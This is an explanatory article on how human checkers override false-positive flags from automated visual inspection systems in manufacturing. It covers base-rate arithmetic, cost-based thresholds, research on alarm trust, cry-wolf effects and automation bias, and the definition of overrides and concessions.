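# Human override of AI quality flags in manufacturing: false positives, confidence displays and override logs

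## How a quality flag is made and why most flags can be wrong

Automated visual inspection uses cameras and software to check manufactured parts. The software compares each part with a standard for good parts and flags it if it is or may be defective. In many factories, a person then examines the flagged part and decides what happens to it. A human override occurs when that person finds the part good and releases it despite the flag. Overrides are routine in electronics manufacturing, where inspection machines flag many good circuit boards. Most of the published figures come from this industry.

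A flag can cost money before anyone has looked at the part. At Roper Corp., a GE Appliances plant in Georgia, AI-powered cameras and sensors check the assembly lines for mistakes. When a camera picks up an anomaly, such as the wrong gasket on an oven, the system shuts down that part of the line and plays loud music until somebody comes. In NPR's *'It can outthink me'* (2026), Bill Good, the company's vice president of manufacturing, puts the cost of halting one assembly line at $300 to $500 a minute, so frequent false flags would be expensive.

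### From image to flag

To assemble a circuit board, one machine applies solder paste to the bare board, another places the components, and a reflow oven melts the paste to join the components to the board. An automated optical inspection (AOI) machine then photographs the result. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025) describes the steps that follow. Software turns the images into physical measurements, such as how far a component has shifted or rotated, and compares them with limits that a test engineer has chosen. If every measurement is within its limits, the board moves to the next process step. Otherwise, it goes to a manual inspection station, where an operator looks at it and either releases it or sends it to rework or scrap. A flag on a board that meets its specification is a false positive, which the industry calls a "false call".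 A defective board that passes inspection is an escape, or slip.

Some production lines add another inspection. *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning* (2023) describes one where a microscope check can add a third label after the machine's and the operator's. One option for that third label is "False Scrap".

An inspection system flags a part when its score crosses a threshold, and there are several ways to get the score. In rule-based vision, the score is the measurement and the threshold is the tolerance. *Design and Development of a Robust Tolerance Optimisation Framework* (Kogileru, McBride and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers mostly set these tolerances from experience and intuition, and often make them too lenient or too strict. A trained classifier learns from images that people have labelled good or defective, and its score, usually between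 0 and 1, is higher the more a new image resembles the defective examples. An anomaly detector learns from good parts only, and its score measures how far a new part departs from them. *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (Hossen, Mistry and Kamal, 2026) describes an anomaly detector for knitted fabric that uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a small code and then rebuilds the image from the code. Because it learned from defect-free fabric, it rebuilds ordinary weave well and holes or oil spots badly. The score is the error between the original and the rebuilt image, and the system flags anything above 0.00245, a threshold specific to this system.

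A threshold on such a scale has to come from data. One method is to run the detector on good images and set the threshold so that a chosen share of them would be flagged. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) used a target of 10%, and the detectors flagged between 4.8% and 6.8% of new good images on average. The result holds for images of the same kind but is not guaranteed if the camera, lighting or material changes.

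A flag often combines many scores, and the rule for combining them can matter as much as the model. Krishnaraj and Chopade (2026), in *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion*, describe a system in series production at Bosch in India that takes 36 images of every fuel injector needle as the needle turns. They tested it on 380 needles, 104 of them bad. When a detection in any one image was enough to reject a needle, the system caught all 104 bad needles but also rejected 57.6% of the good ones. Even a fairly accurate model could produce that figure. If errors were independent across the 36 images, a false detection in about 2.4% of images would be enough.

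Krishnaraj and Chopade then added acceptance rules from the plant's existing quality standards, without changing the models. Under these rules, for example, the system ignores any mark of 8 by 8 pixels or less and accepts grinding marks up to 40 by 30 pixels, but it counts small marks if an image has more than five. False rejections fell to 10.9% of good needles, and the system still caught every bad one. With only 104 bad needles in the test, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%. More than four in five of the false rejections had come from real marks that the specification allowed, or from detections outside the relevant area of the needle.

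### Four outcomes and two rates

An inspection can end in four ways. The system flags a defective part, flags a good part, passes a good part, or passes a defective part. Imagine a batch of 10,000 parts, of which 50 are defective. Suppose the system detects 95% of the defects and flags 2% of the good parts. On average over many such batches, the parts divide like this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
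|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 47.5 (correct flags) | 2.5 (escapes) | 50 |
| Good | 199 (false positives) | 9,751 (correct passes) | 9,950 |
| Total | 246.5 | 9,753.5 | 10,000 |

A defect rate of 0.5% is realistic. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) lists a public dataset of 1,183,747 examples from a Bosch production line, of which 0.6% are anomalous.

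The false-positive rate is the share of good parts that the system flags, which is 199 out of 9,950, or 2%. The share of flags that are wrong is 199 out of 246.5, or about 81%. People confuse the two because both count the same 199 parts and both seem to answer "how often is it wrong?" An engineer who tests the system on a tray of good parts will see about 2% of them flagged. The operator at the manual inspection station never sees the 9,751 good parts that passed, and finds that about 81% of the flagged parts are good. The two can therefore disagree about how often the system is wrong even though both have correct figures.

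In this example, a flagged part is 19% likely to be defective, though people often take "2% false positives" to mean that it is 98% likely. The chance is only 19% because there are so many good parts that the 2% flagged by mistake outnumber the defective parts that are caught. The flag is still informative, since it raises the chance of a defect from 0.5% to 19%, almost fortyfold, while a part that passes has a chance of about 1 in 3,900.

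Hossen and colleagues write the arithmetic in general form. Let π be the share of parts that are defective, R the share of defective parts that the system flags, and F the false-positive rate. The share of all parts that get a flag is πR + (1 − π)F, and it follows that

share of flags that are wrong = (1 − π)F ÷ [πR + (1 − π)F].

On their benchmark of 249 fabric images, 20 of them defective, the screener flagged all 20 defects and 113 of the 229 clean images, so the false-positive rate was 49.3% and 85% of the flags were wrong. They also calculated that if only 1% of images were defective, the system would still flag about half of all images, and 98% of the flags would be wrong. These results come from stored images, with a threshold picked on the same images. A live fabric line could behave differently, but the same arithmetic applies.

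The share of flags that are wrong depends partly on the defect rate, which complicates using it to judge an inspection system. With the example's 95% detection rate and 2% false-positive rate, 29% of flags are wrong when 5% of parts are defective, and about 95% are wrong when 0.1% are defective. A factory that reduces its defect rate therefore gets a larger share of wrong flags from the same machine. At a defect rate of 0.5%, the false-positive rate would have to fall below roughly 0.48% before right flags outnumbered wrong ones.

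Test sets mislead in the opposite direction because their makers include many defects. In the needle test, more than a quarter of the needles were defective, so only 30 of 134 flags (22%) were wrong with the acceptance rules in place. At the same detection and false-positive rates, 10,000 needles from a line with 0.5% defects would yield 50 correct flags and about 1,080 wrong ones, which means 96% of the flags would be wrong.

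Other published figures are shares of all parts made. The French car-parts supplier Valeo set a public data challenge on a platform of the École normale supérieure, with images from a plant that makes power modules. According to Valeo's *AI Powered Visual Inspection for Manufacturing* (2021), the existing AOI machine measured dimensions well but judged surface appearance badly, and "in certain conditions" the parts that it rejected and operators then accepted could reach 10 or 20% of production. Since nearly all parts are good, this share is close to the false-positive rate, and it is five to ten times the 2% of the running example. However, it is an upper figure for bad conditions, from conventional machine vision, and is weak evidence of the rate on a typical day.

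Counts of flags alone look worse. Kogileru and colleagues, working with Elite Electronic Systems, a manufacturer in Northern Ireland, found 54,019 false flags and 544 true defects in solder inspections of 917 different parts, so 99% of flags were wrong. Pfab and Rothering report the same proportion in a public dataset of items that an AOI machine had flagged. Neither count includes the solder joints that passed, so neither gives a false-positive rate, which could be quite low. If the 54,019 false flags came from ten million good joints, the rate would be about 0.5%.

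A plant-wide average also hides large differences between components. In the sample Kogileru and colleagues published, one component had 1,756 false flags and no true defects, while another had 25 false flags and 27 true defects. An operator who immediately clears every flag on the first component will almost never be wrong, but doing the same for the second would release a defective part about half the time.

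In what follows, "positive" means flagged as defective, but sources use the word differently. Valeo uses it for a good part, so a "false positive" in its scoring formula is an escape. *Comparing visual inspection methods for parenteral products in hospital pharmacy* (Jambon, Forat and colleagues, 2024) defines a false positive as a defective vial that the inspection rates as good, but the false-positive percentages in its results match the vials without defects. A reader who takes such a figure at face value can mistake a nuisance for a safety problem, or the reverse.

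### When a wrong flag is worth its cost

A threshold can be well set even if four flags in five are wrong, depending on how much a false rejection costs compared with a false acceptance. Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* that a false rejection wastes a good product, while a false acceptance may send a defect further down the production process. For that reason, their design passes ambiguous units to a person.

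The best threshold follows from the two costs. Let p be the probability that a particular part is defective, c the cost of a false flag, and E the cost of an escape. If the system flags the part, the flag is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and the expected cost is (1 − p)c. If the system passes the part, the pass is a mistake with probability p, and the expected cost is pE. Flagging is cheaper when pE is greater than (1 − p)c, which rearranges to

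flag when p > c ÷ (c + E).

If a false flag costs $5 for a couple of minutes of an operator's time, and a missed defect costs $500 for a repair or a return, the system should flag any part whose chance of being defective is above 5 ÷ 505, or about 1%. It should send a part to the station even when the part is 98% likely to be good, because roughly a hundred unnecessary checks cost as much as one missed defect.

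At these prices, the 199 false flags in the batch of 10,000 parts cost $995 and the 2.5 escapes cost $1,250, a total of $2,245. Without any inspection, the 50 defects would cost $25,000. An operator who complains about wasted time is right that 81% of the flags are false, but the company would still lose money by switching the system off.

Valeo's scoring formula weights the two errors in nearly the same ratio. It counts one point for each good part rejected and 100 points for each bad part accepted, which implies a threshold of 1 ÷ 101, again about 1%. Valeo says it chose this ratio to fit the industrial impact of quality problems. Pfab and Rothering set comparable priorities for software that would clear false calls before they reach an operator. It should remove at least 40% of the false calls while letting through no more than 1% of the real defects.

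The plant in Northern Ireland comes closer to breaking even. It had about 99 false flags for every true defect, so at $5 per flag it would spend $496 to prevent one $500 escape. The flags are barely worth it on average, and those for measurements just outside tolerance would lose money, because these are less likely to be real defects than measurements far outside it. But the $500 is an invented figure. Kogileru and colleagues have medical, defence and automotive boards in mind, where a single escape can cost far more. At $5,000 per escape, the same flags would save about ten times what they cost.

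The threshold changes with the cost of each kind of error. According to *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*, false positives deserve more weight when flagged items go straight to waste and a second inspection will catch whatever the first one missed, while misses deserve more weight when the product leaves the factory right after the check, as with a test of food for dangerous bacteria. False positives also cost more on a line that stops at each flag. If a false flag halts the line for one minute at the cost Good gives, $300 to $500, and an escape still costs $500, the threshold rises to between about 38% and 50%. The same camera and model should then leave some parts unflagged that should be flagged at a manual inspection station.

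The formula requires a true probability, and many scores are not true probabilities. It also assumes that costs add up, so that the thousandth false flag of the day costs as much as the first. This holds as long as the station has spare time. If each check takes a minute, the 246 flags in the example take about four hours. A false-positive rate of 10% would produce over 1,040 flags and more than 17 hours of checking. If all the parts arrive in one eight-hour shift, the plant has to hire a second and third checker, delay deliveries, or spend less time checking each part, and a false flag no longer costs $5.

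### The person at the station

The derivation also assumes that the person who checks a flag always judges it correctly, which is its weakest assumption.

Studies suggest that people who inspect without help from a machine also make many errors. *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (See) reports an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in which 82 inspectors from the American nuclear weapons complex examined 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly above the industry average of 80% that See cites. They also rejected 35% of the good parts, which See notes is unusually high for visual inspection and which may be related to what the parts are for. An earlier presentation from the same project, *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014), summarizes research since the 1950s showing that error rates of 20 to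 30% are common, that misses are more frequent than false rejections, and that no defect is so obvious that all inspectors find it. For machined products, *Improving Manufacturing Applications of Machine Learning by Understanding Defect Classification* reports that people who inspect every item find 50 to 80% of the defective ones, and that reaching the upper end takes considerable training.

Human inspectors are sometimes more accurate than machines. Jambon and colleagues had three hospital pharmacy technicians inspect 16 test vials for glass, fibres and stopper fragments, using two manual methods. The technicians made no mistakes in 96 inspections. The automated machine was wrong in 22% of its inspections of large vials and 75% of its inspections of small ones, and it flagged defect-free vials about a third of the time. However, the technicians had an advantage because they had passed a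 sight test and then trained on the collection from which the 16 vials came.

Quality control methods often ignore such errors. Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini (2025), in *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors*, point out that the classical standards for accepting or rejecting a lot from a sample, including ISO 2859, assume that inspectors make no errors. Real inspectors make both kinds of mistake, so a plan that assumes otherwise will accept bad lots and reject good ones more often than its designers calculated.

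Applying See's two rates to the running example can only illustrate the scale, because the inspectors in that experiment were not checking a machine's flags. Of the 47.5 defective parts that reach the station, the checker catches about 40 and releases about 7. The machine has already missed 2.5, so nearly 10 of the 50 defective parts get through, about four times as many as the machine alone let pass. The checker also rejects about 70 of the 199 good parts at the station.

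Checkers raise the threshold much more by rejecting good parts than by missing defects. If they catch only a share h of the flagged defects, a correct flag saves an average of hE instead of E, and the rule becomes p > c ÷ (c + hE). With h at 85%, the threshold rises only from 0.99% to 1.16%. But if a part is worth $50 and checkers wrongly scrap 35% of the flagged good parts, a false flag costs $5 for the check plus an average of $17.50 in lost product, and the threshold rises above 4%. A plant whose checkers scrap good parts will set the threshold too low if it counts only operator time as the cost of a false flag.

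Mistakes by human checkers also make the count of wrong flags less reliable, because in most factories a flag counts as wrong when a person says it is. In *A Real-Time On-Device Defect Detection Framework for Laser Power-Meter Sensors* (2025), most of the apparent false positives turned out to be faint but genuine flaws in sensors that human inspectors had labelled good. This partly vindicates the machine, but the paper also proposes changing the inspection specification so that these borderline marks count as defects. A flag on a real mark is still a false positive as long as the specification permits that mark.

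So far h has been a fixed number. The case for a low threshold is much weaker if h falls as false flags increase, because checkers tire or stop expecting to find defects. The system in the example sends 47.5 defective parts and 199 good ones to the station. A less sensitive system that detects 90% of defects and flags 0.5% of good parts sends 45 defective parts and about 50 good ones. If a checker catches 80% of the defective parts sent by the first system, 38 are stopped. The second system does better if its checker, who has about a quarter as many false flags to review, catches more than 84%.

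## How people respond to flags that are often wrong

Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested how people respond to unreliable warnings, usually with students at simulated control panels and inspection tasks, and sometimes with radiologists or airport screeners. These experiments can show whether people tend to catch a smaller share of defects when false flags are common, but the effect may be much larger or smaller for a trained inspector on an eight-hour shift.

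### Why accuracy is the wrong measure of a checker

A plant manager might judge a checker by the share of flags the checker judged correctly. In the running example, 10,000 parts produce 47.5 flags on defective parts and 199 on good ones. The table compares five checkers, using the earlier costs of $500 for an escape, $50 for a good part scrapped and $5 for each false flag examined. The escapes include the 2.5 defective parts that the system did not flag.

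| Checker | Flags cleared | Right on | Escapes | Good parts rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clears every flag without looking | 100% | 81% | 50 | 0 | $25,000 |
| Clears 81% of flags at random | 81% | 69% | 41 | 38 | $22,300 |
| Rejects every flag without looking | 0% | 19% | 2.5 | 199 | $11,200 |
| Looks; misses 15% of true flags, confirms 35% of false ones | 55% | 69% | 10 | 70 | $9,300 |
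| Looks; misses 10% of true flags, confirms 2% of false ones | 81% | 96% | 7 | 4 | $4,800 |

A checker who clears every flag is right 81% of the time but releases every defect the system found. A checker with the Sandia inspectors' error rates (fourth row) is right only 69% of the time but stops 40 of those defects, which saves the company more than $15,000 compared with clearing everything. Even rejecting everything costs less than half as much as clearing everything, although it is right on only 19% of flags.

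Accuracy gives these misleading rankings because it counts every mistake as one mistake, and most of the opportunities for a mistake are good parts. Let q be the share of flags that are right, h the share of true flags that the checker confirms, and r the share of false flags that the checker also confirms. Then

accuracy = qh + (1 − q)(1 − r).

When q is 19%, a drop in h from 90% to 80% lowers a checker's accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. At the plant in Northern Ireland, where about 1% of flags were right, the same drop would lower accuracy by about 0.1 points, and a checker who released every defect could still be right on 99% of flags. A plant therefore has to measure h and r separately and estimate how much each kind of error costs.

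### Compliance and reliance

People can trust an inspection system in two ways. Compliance means acting on a flag, for example by pulling the part. Reliance means trusting the absence of a flag and leaving the part alone. Joachim Meyer drew this distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), having suggested it after an earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001).

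Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012) that, in theory, compliance should depend on the share of flags that are right (the positive predictive value), and reliance on the share of unflagged parts that are good (the negative predictive value). False positives lower the first value and misses lower the second. In the running example the values are 19% and 99.97%, so a checker who reasoned this way would doubt each flag and hardly ever worry about a part that had passed.

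People's compliance with an alert and their reliance on it are not fully separate. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range. One group worked unaided and another had a perfect voice alert. The third group's alert never missed a failure but gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials, and the fourth group's gave no false alarms but missed 32 of 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

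After a true alert, students took 1.69 seconds to respond with the alert that gave false alarms, 0.37 seconds with the one that missed failures, and 0.91 seconds with no alert. The false alarms had reduced compliance so much that students reacted more slowly than they would have unaided. They also reduced reliance. The alert that gave false alarms was never silent during a failure, so students could have given the joystick their full attention whenever it was silent. But their tracking was worse than that of students with the perfect alert, which suggests that they kept glancing at the gauge. Misses reduced reliance but not compliance.

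These results come from about eight students per group, and the alert that gave false alarms sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so it may have kept drawing attention to the gauge just by sounding so often. Wiczorek and colleagues removed that difference by showing 60 students a red or green cue before every image. The students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers and got feedback after every answer. When 75% of the red cues were right, students did not use the green cues, although 90% of those were right. They did use the green cues when 95% of the red cues were right. Changing how often the green cues were right did not affect how students responded to the red ones.

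False alarms did wider damage than misses in this study, even though the cues and feedback made both errors equally visible. The earlier explanation, that people notice false alarms more easily, therefore doesn't account for the result. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more, so any reason to doubt a system makes them stop trusting that no alarm means no problem.

A larger set of experiments found no such spillover. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), students did quality control, among other tasks, in a simulated chemical plant. A light turned red or green for each container, and it turned red for 80% of faulty containers and 40% of good ones. The experiments varied the share of red lights that were right from 10% to 90% by changing how many containers were faulty. In the first experiment,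 students left the green lights alone just as consistently when 10% of red lights were right as when 50% were. However, the design changed how often both red and green lights were right, so it tests the question less directly.

On many production lines, unflagged boards go straight to the next process step, so a checker has no chance to distrust them. If people came to rely less on the system, this would have to show in other ways. For example, an operator might search a whole board when the system has flagged one joint, or a manager might keep a second manual inspection that the system was supposed to replace.

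### Three behaviours that look alike in a log

At least three kinds of behaviour can produce a high rate of clearing flags. For example, two of the checkers in the table each clear 81% of flags, but one examines each part carefully and lets 7 defects escape in total, while the other clears flags at random and lets 41 escape. A log that records only how many flags each person cleared would show no difference between them.

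The checker may be using the base rate sensibly, by examining every part but requiring more evidence of a defect when flags of that kind are usually wrong. The same faint mark can then justify rejecting one component and releasing another. If a part costs $50 and an escape costs $500, rejecting is cheaper when the chance of a defect is above 50 ÷ 550, or about 9%, which is odds of 1 to 10. In the running example, the odds that a flagged part is defective start at about 1 to 4, so the checker should release it only if what they see is at least 2.4 times as common on good parts as on defective ones. On a component with 99 false flags for every true one, the odds start at 1 to 99, so the checker should reject only if what they see is about ten times as common on defective parts as on good ones.

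In the "cry wolf" effect, people respond more slowly to alarms, or stop responding, because earlier ones were false. Few stop altogether. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about 90% of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true, so someone told that a quarter of alarms were true would respond to about a quarter of them. About 10% responded to all or none.

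Matching is a poor policy for people who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. To them, every alarm is equally likely to be right, so the best response to one is the best response to all. The random checker in the table follows a matching policy. That checker is right less often than one who clears everything, and costs the company about twice as much as one who rejects everything.

In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 56 students had no way to check whether an alarm was right. Students for whom 10% of alarms were right responded to about 16% of all alarms in the second half of the session, while those for whom 70% or 90% were right responded to nearly all. Individual students again followed different policies, which the averages don't show. Of the 35 students for whom half the alarms or fewer were right, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 responded to only some, and three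 responded to practically all.

Ignoring the alarms was the best policy for these students. They lost two points for a wrong response to an alarm, the same as for a missed fault, so alarms that were right less than half the time were not worth acting on. At the factory prices above, the break-even point is 9% instead of 50%, so a checker who cannot inspect the parts should reject those whose flags are right 19% of the time and release those whose flags are right 1% of the time. Whether a weak response to alarms counts as a failure therefore depends on the losses from each kind of error as well as the share of false alarms.

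A checker may also clear flags without looking, even though the part or its image is in front of them. An operator who learns that the flags on one component are always wrong may reasonably stop checking them, but then carry the habit over to another component whose flags are often right.

The students in Manzey's study could ignore an alarm by doing nothing, because each container moved on after five seconds. At a manual inspection station, the board stays in place until the operator enters a verdict. An operator who has started ignoring flags still has to press a button, and the log records a "false call" just as it would after a careful look.

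### When defects are rare

People can also miss a larger share of defects just because defects are rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect, or rare-target effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that it also affects trained radiologists and airport screeners.

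When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they call something a target, and they give up the search sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which searchers looked at fewer objects in each image as targets became rarer. Demanding more evidence can be a sensible use of the base rate, but giving up sooner is closer to clearing without looking. At an AOI station, the machine has usually marked the suspect joint, so the search is short and how much evidence the checker demands probably matters more.

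Signal detection theory separates a person's ability from the amount of evidence they demand. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the person tells defective parts from good ones. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence they want before they reject. Both come from the two rates that accuracy mixes together:

d′ = z(h) − z(r) and c = −½ [z(h) + z(r)],

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A positive c means a leaning towards release. The rare-target effect is mostly a rise in c with little change in d′.

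The careful checker in the table, who confirms 90% of true flags and 2% of false ones, has a d′ of 3.3 and a c of 0.39. If c rises to 1.0 while the checker's eyesight and skill stay the same, the checker misses 25% of true flags, and total escapes double from 7 to 14. The checker also rejects three fewer good parts, so accuracy falls by less than two points, from 96% to 95%.

Moving c the other way would save money. At the prices used here, the cheapest setting for this checker is about −0.26. The checker would then catch 97% of true flags, reject about 16 good parts, and cost the company about $3,700 instead of $4,800. Accuracy would fall to 93%. A supervisor who praised checkers for being right more often would push them away from the best setting. (The calculation assumes that the evidence from good and defective parts follows two normal curves of equal width, which real defects may not.)

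The share of defective parts at the station depends on the inspection system as well as the production line. In the running example it is 19%, and the less sensitive system at the end of the last section would raise it to 47%. At the Northern Irish plant it was 1%, the same as in the rare-target condition that Wolfe and colleagues used. The less sensitive system would perform better overall if it raised the checker's catch rate from 80% to above 84%, and a gain of that size looks plausible given how much misses increased in the search experiments. But those experiments mostly compared target rates of 50% with rates of 10% or less, so it is uncertain how much of the effect is present at 19%.

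Telling people to be careful is unlikely to be enough. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only one increased the detection of rare targets. It placed short bursts, in which targets were common and people received feedback, between longer periods without feedback. It also increased false alarms. If rejecting a good part costs $50 and an escaped defect costs $500, a plant could accept up to ten more false rejections for each extra defect caught.

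### Accepting wrong flags

The opposite error is automation bias, in which a person accepts an automated system's wrong decision. At the manual inspection station, this means confirming a false flag and scrapping or reworking a good part. Automation bias raises r, while the cry-wolf effect lowers h.

Both can occur in the same people. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students whose alert gave false alarms responded slowly to true alerts but also accepted 35% of the false ones. Unaided students had a d′ of 3.03, which corresponds to about 6% or 7% errors of each kind for someone with no bias toward either response. The students with the alert were therefore still influenced by it, even though they checked it against the gauge.

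Experience does not necessarily make people resist an aid's advice. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, certified airport screeners followed a diagnostic aid more often than novices did, both when it raised an alarm and when it did not. In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, people worked with an aid that was right 80% of the time. Their decisions were slower and less accurate when it was wrong, and the loss of accuracy differed between two genetic groups. The extra time suggests that many people noticed that the aid contradicted what they saw but did not always trust their own eyes.

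Automation bias may be a greater danger with a good system than with a bad one. In a study by Manzey and colleagues, students who could check alarms made the correct final decision on 98% of them in the group where 10% of alarms were right, but on only 82% in the group where 70% were right. The first group checked nearly every alarm, while the second often acted without checking and so accepted false ones. A plant that replaces a poor inspection system with a better one might see checkers scrap a larger share of the good parts that reach them.

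Checkers can also overrule a good system too often. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024), people who compared faces with the help of a system that was right 95% of the time did worse than the system would have done alone, even when they said they trusted it. In the study by Wiczorek and colleagues, students who had both the cues and the images reached a d′ of about 2.4, while the best cues alone would have given 3.03. This is less of a concern at a station where 81% of flags are wrong, since confirming every flag would waste 199 good parts, but it becomes a concern if the system judges parts better than its checkers do.

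### Do false positives destroy trust?

How much people trust an inspection system is different from how they act on its flags, though the two are often confused in the claim that false positives destroy trust. In the study of airport screeners, certified screeners followed the aid more than novices did, but the two groups gave it similar trust ratings. Trust also depends on what people expect. According to *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people trusted an automatic target-recognition system more if the researchers had told them which kind of error it tended to make.

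*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) cites a common rule of thumb, from earlier work by Wickens and Dixon, that an automated aid may be worse than none if its reliability is below 70 to 75%. This rule is hard to apply to inspection because reliability can be measured in very different ways. The system in the running example is correct on 98% of all parts but only 19% of the parts it flags, so whether it meets the threshold depends on which figure is used.

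How people respond to flags depends heavily on whether they can check them. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 80 students could open an image that always showed the true state of the container. A check took about eight seconds, during which they could not earn points on an arithmetic task. The cry-wolf effect nearly disappeared. Even when only 10% of alarms were right, students checked almost all of them, and no student ignored nine in ten.

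The tendency to ignore most alarms did not return when checks took longer. In a third experiment, with 60 students, a check took about 14 seconds. The students checked slightly less often overall, but only three ignored more than 80% of alarms. In the fourth experiment, another 60 students had eight-second checks and an additional task to do at the same time. When 10% of alarms were right, the 12 students in that group ignored most of them, and three ignored more than 90%. When 30% were right, checking was still the most common response.

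In the experiments, pressure from other work did more to bring back the cry-wolf effect than the effort of each check did. In the running example, a 10% false-positive rate produces 17 hours of checking. If one person had to do all of it, the experiments give good reason to expect them to skip some checks. At 2%, most flags would still be wrong, but that person would have time to check each one properly.

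Checking the alarms reduced the students' output. Among students for whom half the alarms or fewer were right, those who could check completed about 19% fewer arithmetic orders than those who could not. They also seemed more willing to risk a false rejection than a miss, even though both carried the same points penalty. In a factory, where a miss usually costs more than a false rejection, that caution would often be worth the time.

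Showing a plant's checker an image may not have the same effect. Manzey's images always showed the right answer, and each session lasted minutes. The students in Dixon and colleagues' study could also see the raw data, on a gauge that stayed on the screen, but it was hard to read while steering. With the false alarms, their d′ was 2.04, compared with 3.03 for unaided students. Raw data seems to protect people from the cry-wolf effect when they can read it quickly and it settles the question, but a dim photograph of a solder joint may be slow to read and inconclusive.

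### What happens when checkers learn the outcome

In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) tested whether checkers do better when they learn which parts were really defective. In a simulated quality-control task, 80 students used the length of bars in a picture to judge whether a product was faulty, helped by a green or red cue. For half of them the cues were right 90% of the time, which made the aid better than an unaided person. For the other half the cues were right 70% of the time, which made it worse. Half of each group learned after every decision whether they had been right.

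Students without feedback used the good aid too little. Feedback led them to trust it more, use it more and perform better with it. Students also used the poor aid when they would have done better alone, even with feedback. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people think of the aid as a teammate whose opinion deserves some weight, however often it is wrong.

In a more recent experiment, however, people's trust in an aid fell whether the aid was getting better or worse. In that experiment, reported in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), the aid's reliability changed during the session and people received immediate feedback on their performance.

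Feedback can make people miss more defects when defects are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies in which people who received feedback missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, an effect that faded without feedback. This happened when people looked for road hazards and when both experts and novices identified abnormal blood cells. Feedback probably teaches people how rare targets are, so each confirmation that nothing was there makes them more likely to say so again.

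Without feedback, people who sort items one at a time along a continuous scale may start to include borderline cases in a category when it becomes rare. Caruso and colleagues describe this as nearly the reverse of the rare-target effect, though it has not appeared reliably in visual search. Checking a flagged solder joint is probably closer to sorting than to search, because the machine has already located the joint. If a plant reduced its defect rate and gave its checkers no feedback, they might scrap more good boards for marks they used to accept.

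The findings of the two experiments, on quality control and on rare targets, can both be right because the feedback differed. Half of the products that Wiczorek and Meyer used were faulty, so students often heard about both kinds of error. Feedback at the station would be lopsided. In the running example, the careful checker would be told roughly 195 times that a cleared part was good and roughly five times that it was defective. The emphasis of the feedback also seems to matter. In a simulated mammography task that Caruso and colleagues describe, exaggerated feedback about misses reversed the usual bias and made people too ready to report a cancer.

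## What an override is and who may make it

The students in those experiments could accept a warning, ignore it or check it. A checker in a factory can also send the part to rework, ask permission to use a defective part, or switch the inspection off. These actions differ in what they imply about the part and in how many parts they affect, so a plant has good reason to reserve some of them for particular people.

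### What counts as an override

An override is any human decision that replaces the system's result for a part. Most overrides clear a flag, but a person can also reject a part that the system passed, for example when an assembler further down the line notices a missing component.

Overriding a flag and overriding a pass require very different evidence. At the earlier prices, rejecting a part saves money once the odds of a defect exceed 1 to 10. A flagged part in the running example already exceeds those odds, so the checker needs evidence that it is good. A part that the AI passed starts at about 1 to 3,900, so to justify scrapping it, the visible evidence must be about 390 times as common on defective parts as on good ones. A missing component easily meets that standard, but a faint mark does not. Setting the part aside for a $5 check requires only a tenth of that ratio, so a plant can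 let anyone on the line hold a part.

A requested check differs from an override because the system has given no verdict to replace. The design by Sapoutzoglou and colleagues passes ambiguous units to a person, and accepting one of those units doesn't mean that the system was wrong. This difference is unclear at many stations. An AOI machine may record "fail" for every flagged board while everyone in the plant treats a fail as a request to look. Clearing such a flag replaces a recorded verdict, so it counts as an override, but a plant that overrides 81% of these flags is running as intended. If flagged parts went straight to scrap unless somebody objected, the same 81% would mean that four in five of them avoided scrap only because somebody did.

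A checker who clears a flag is claiming that the part meets its specification. A concession, by contrast, is permission to use or release a product that does not conform to its specified requirements, generally within stated limits, for a limited quantity or period, and for a specific use. ERA's *Concession*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, reproduces this definition from ISO 9000, the international vocabulary of quality management. An operator who sees a real scratch, thinks it harmless and presses "false call" has in effect granted a concession without the authority to do so. The log will also be misleading, because it will record a correct flag as a false one.

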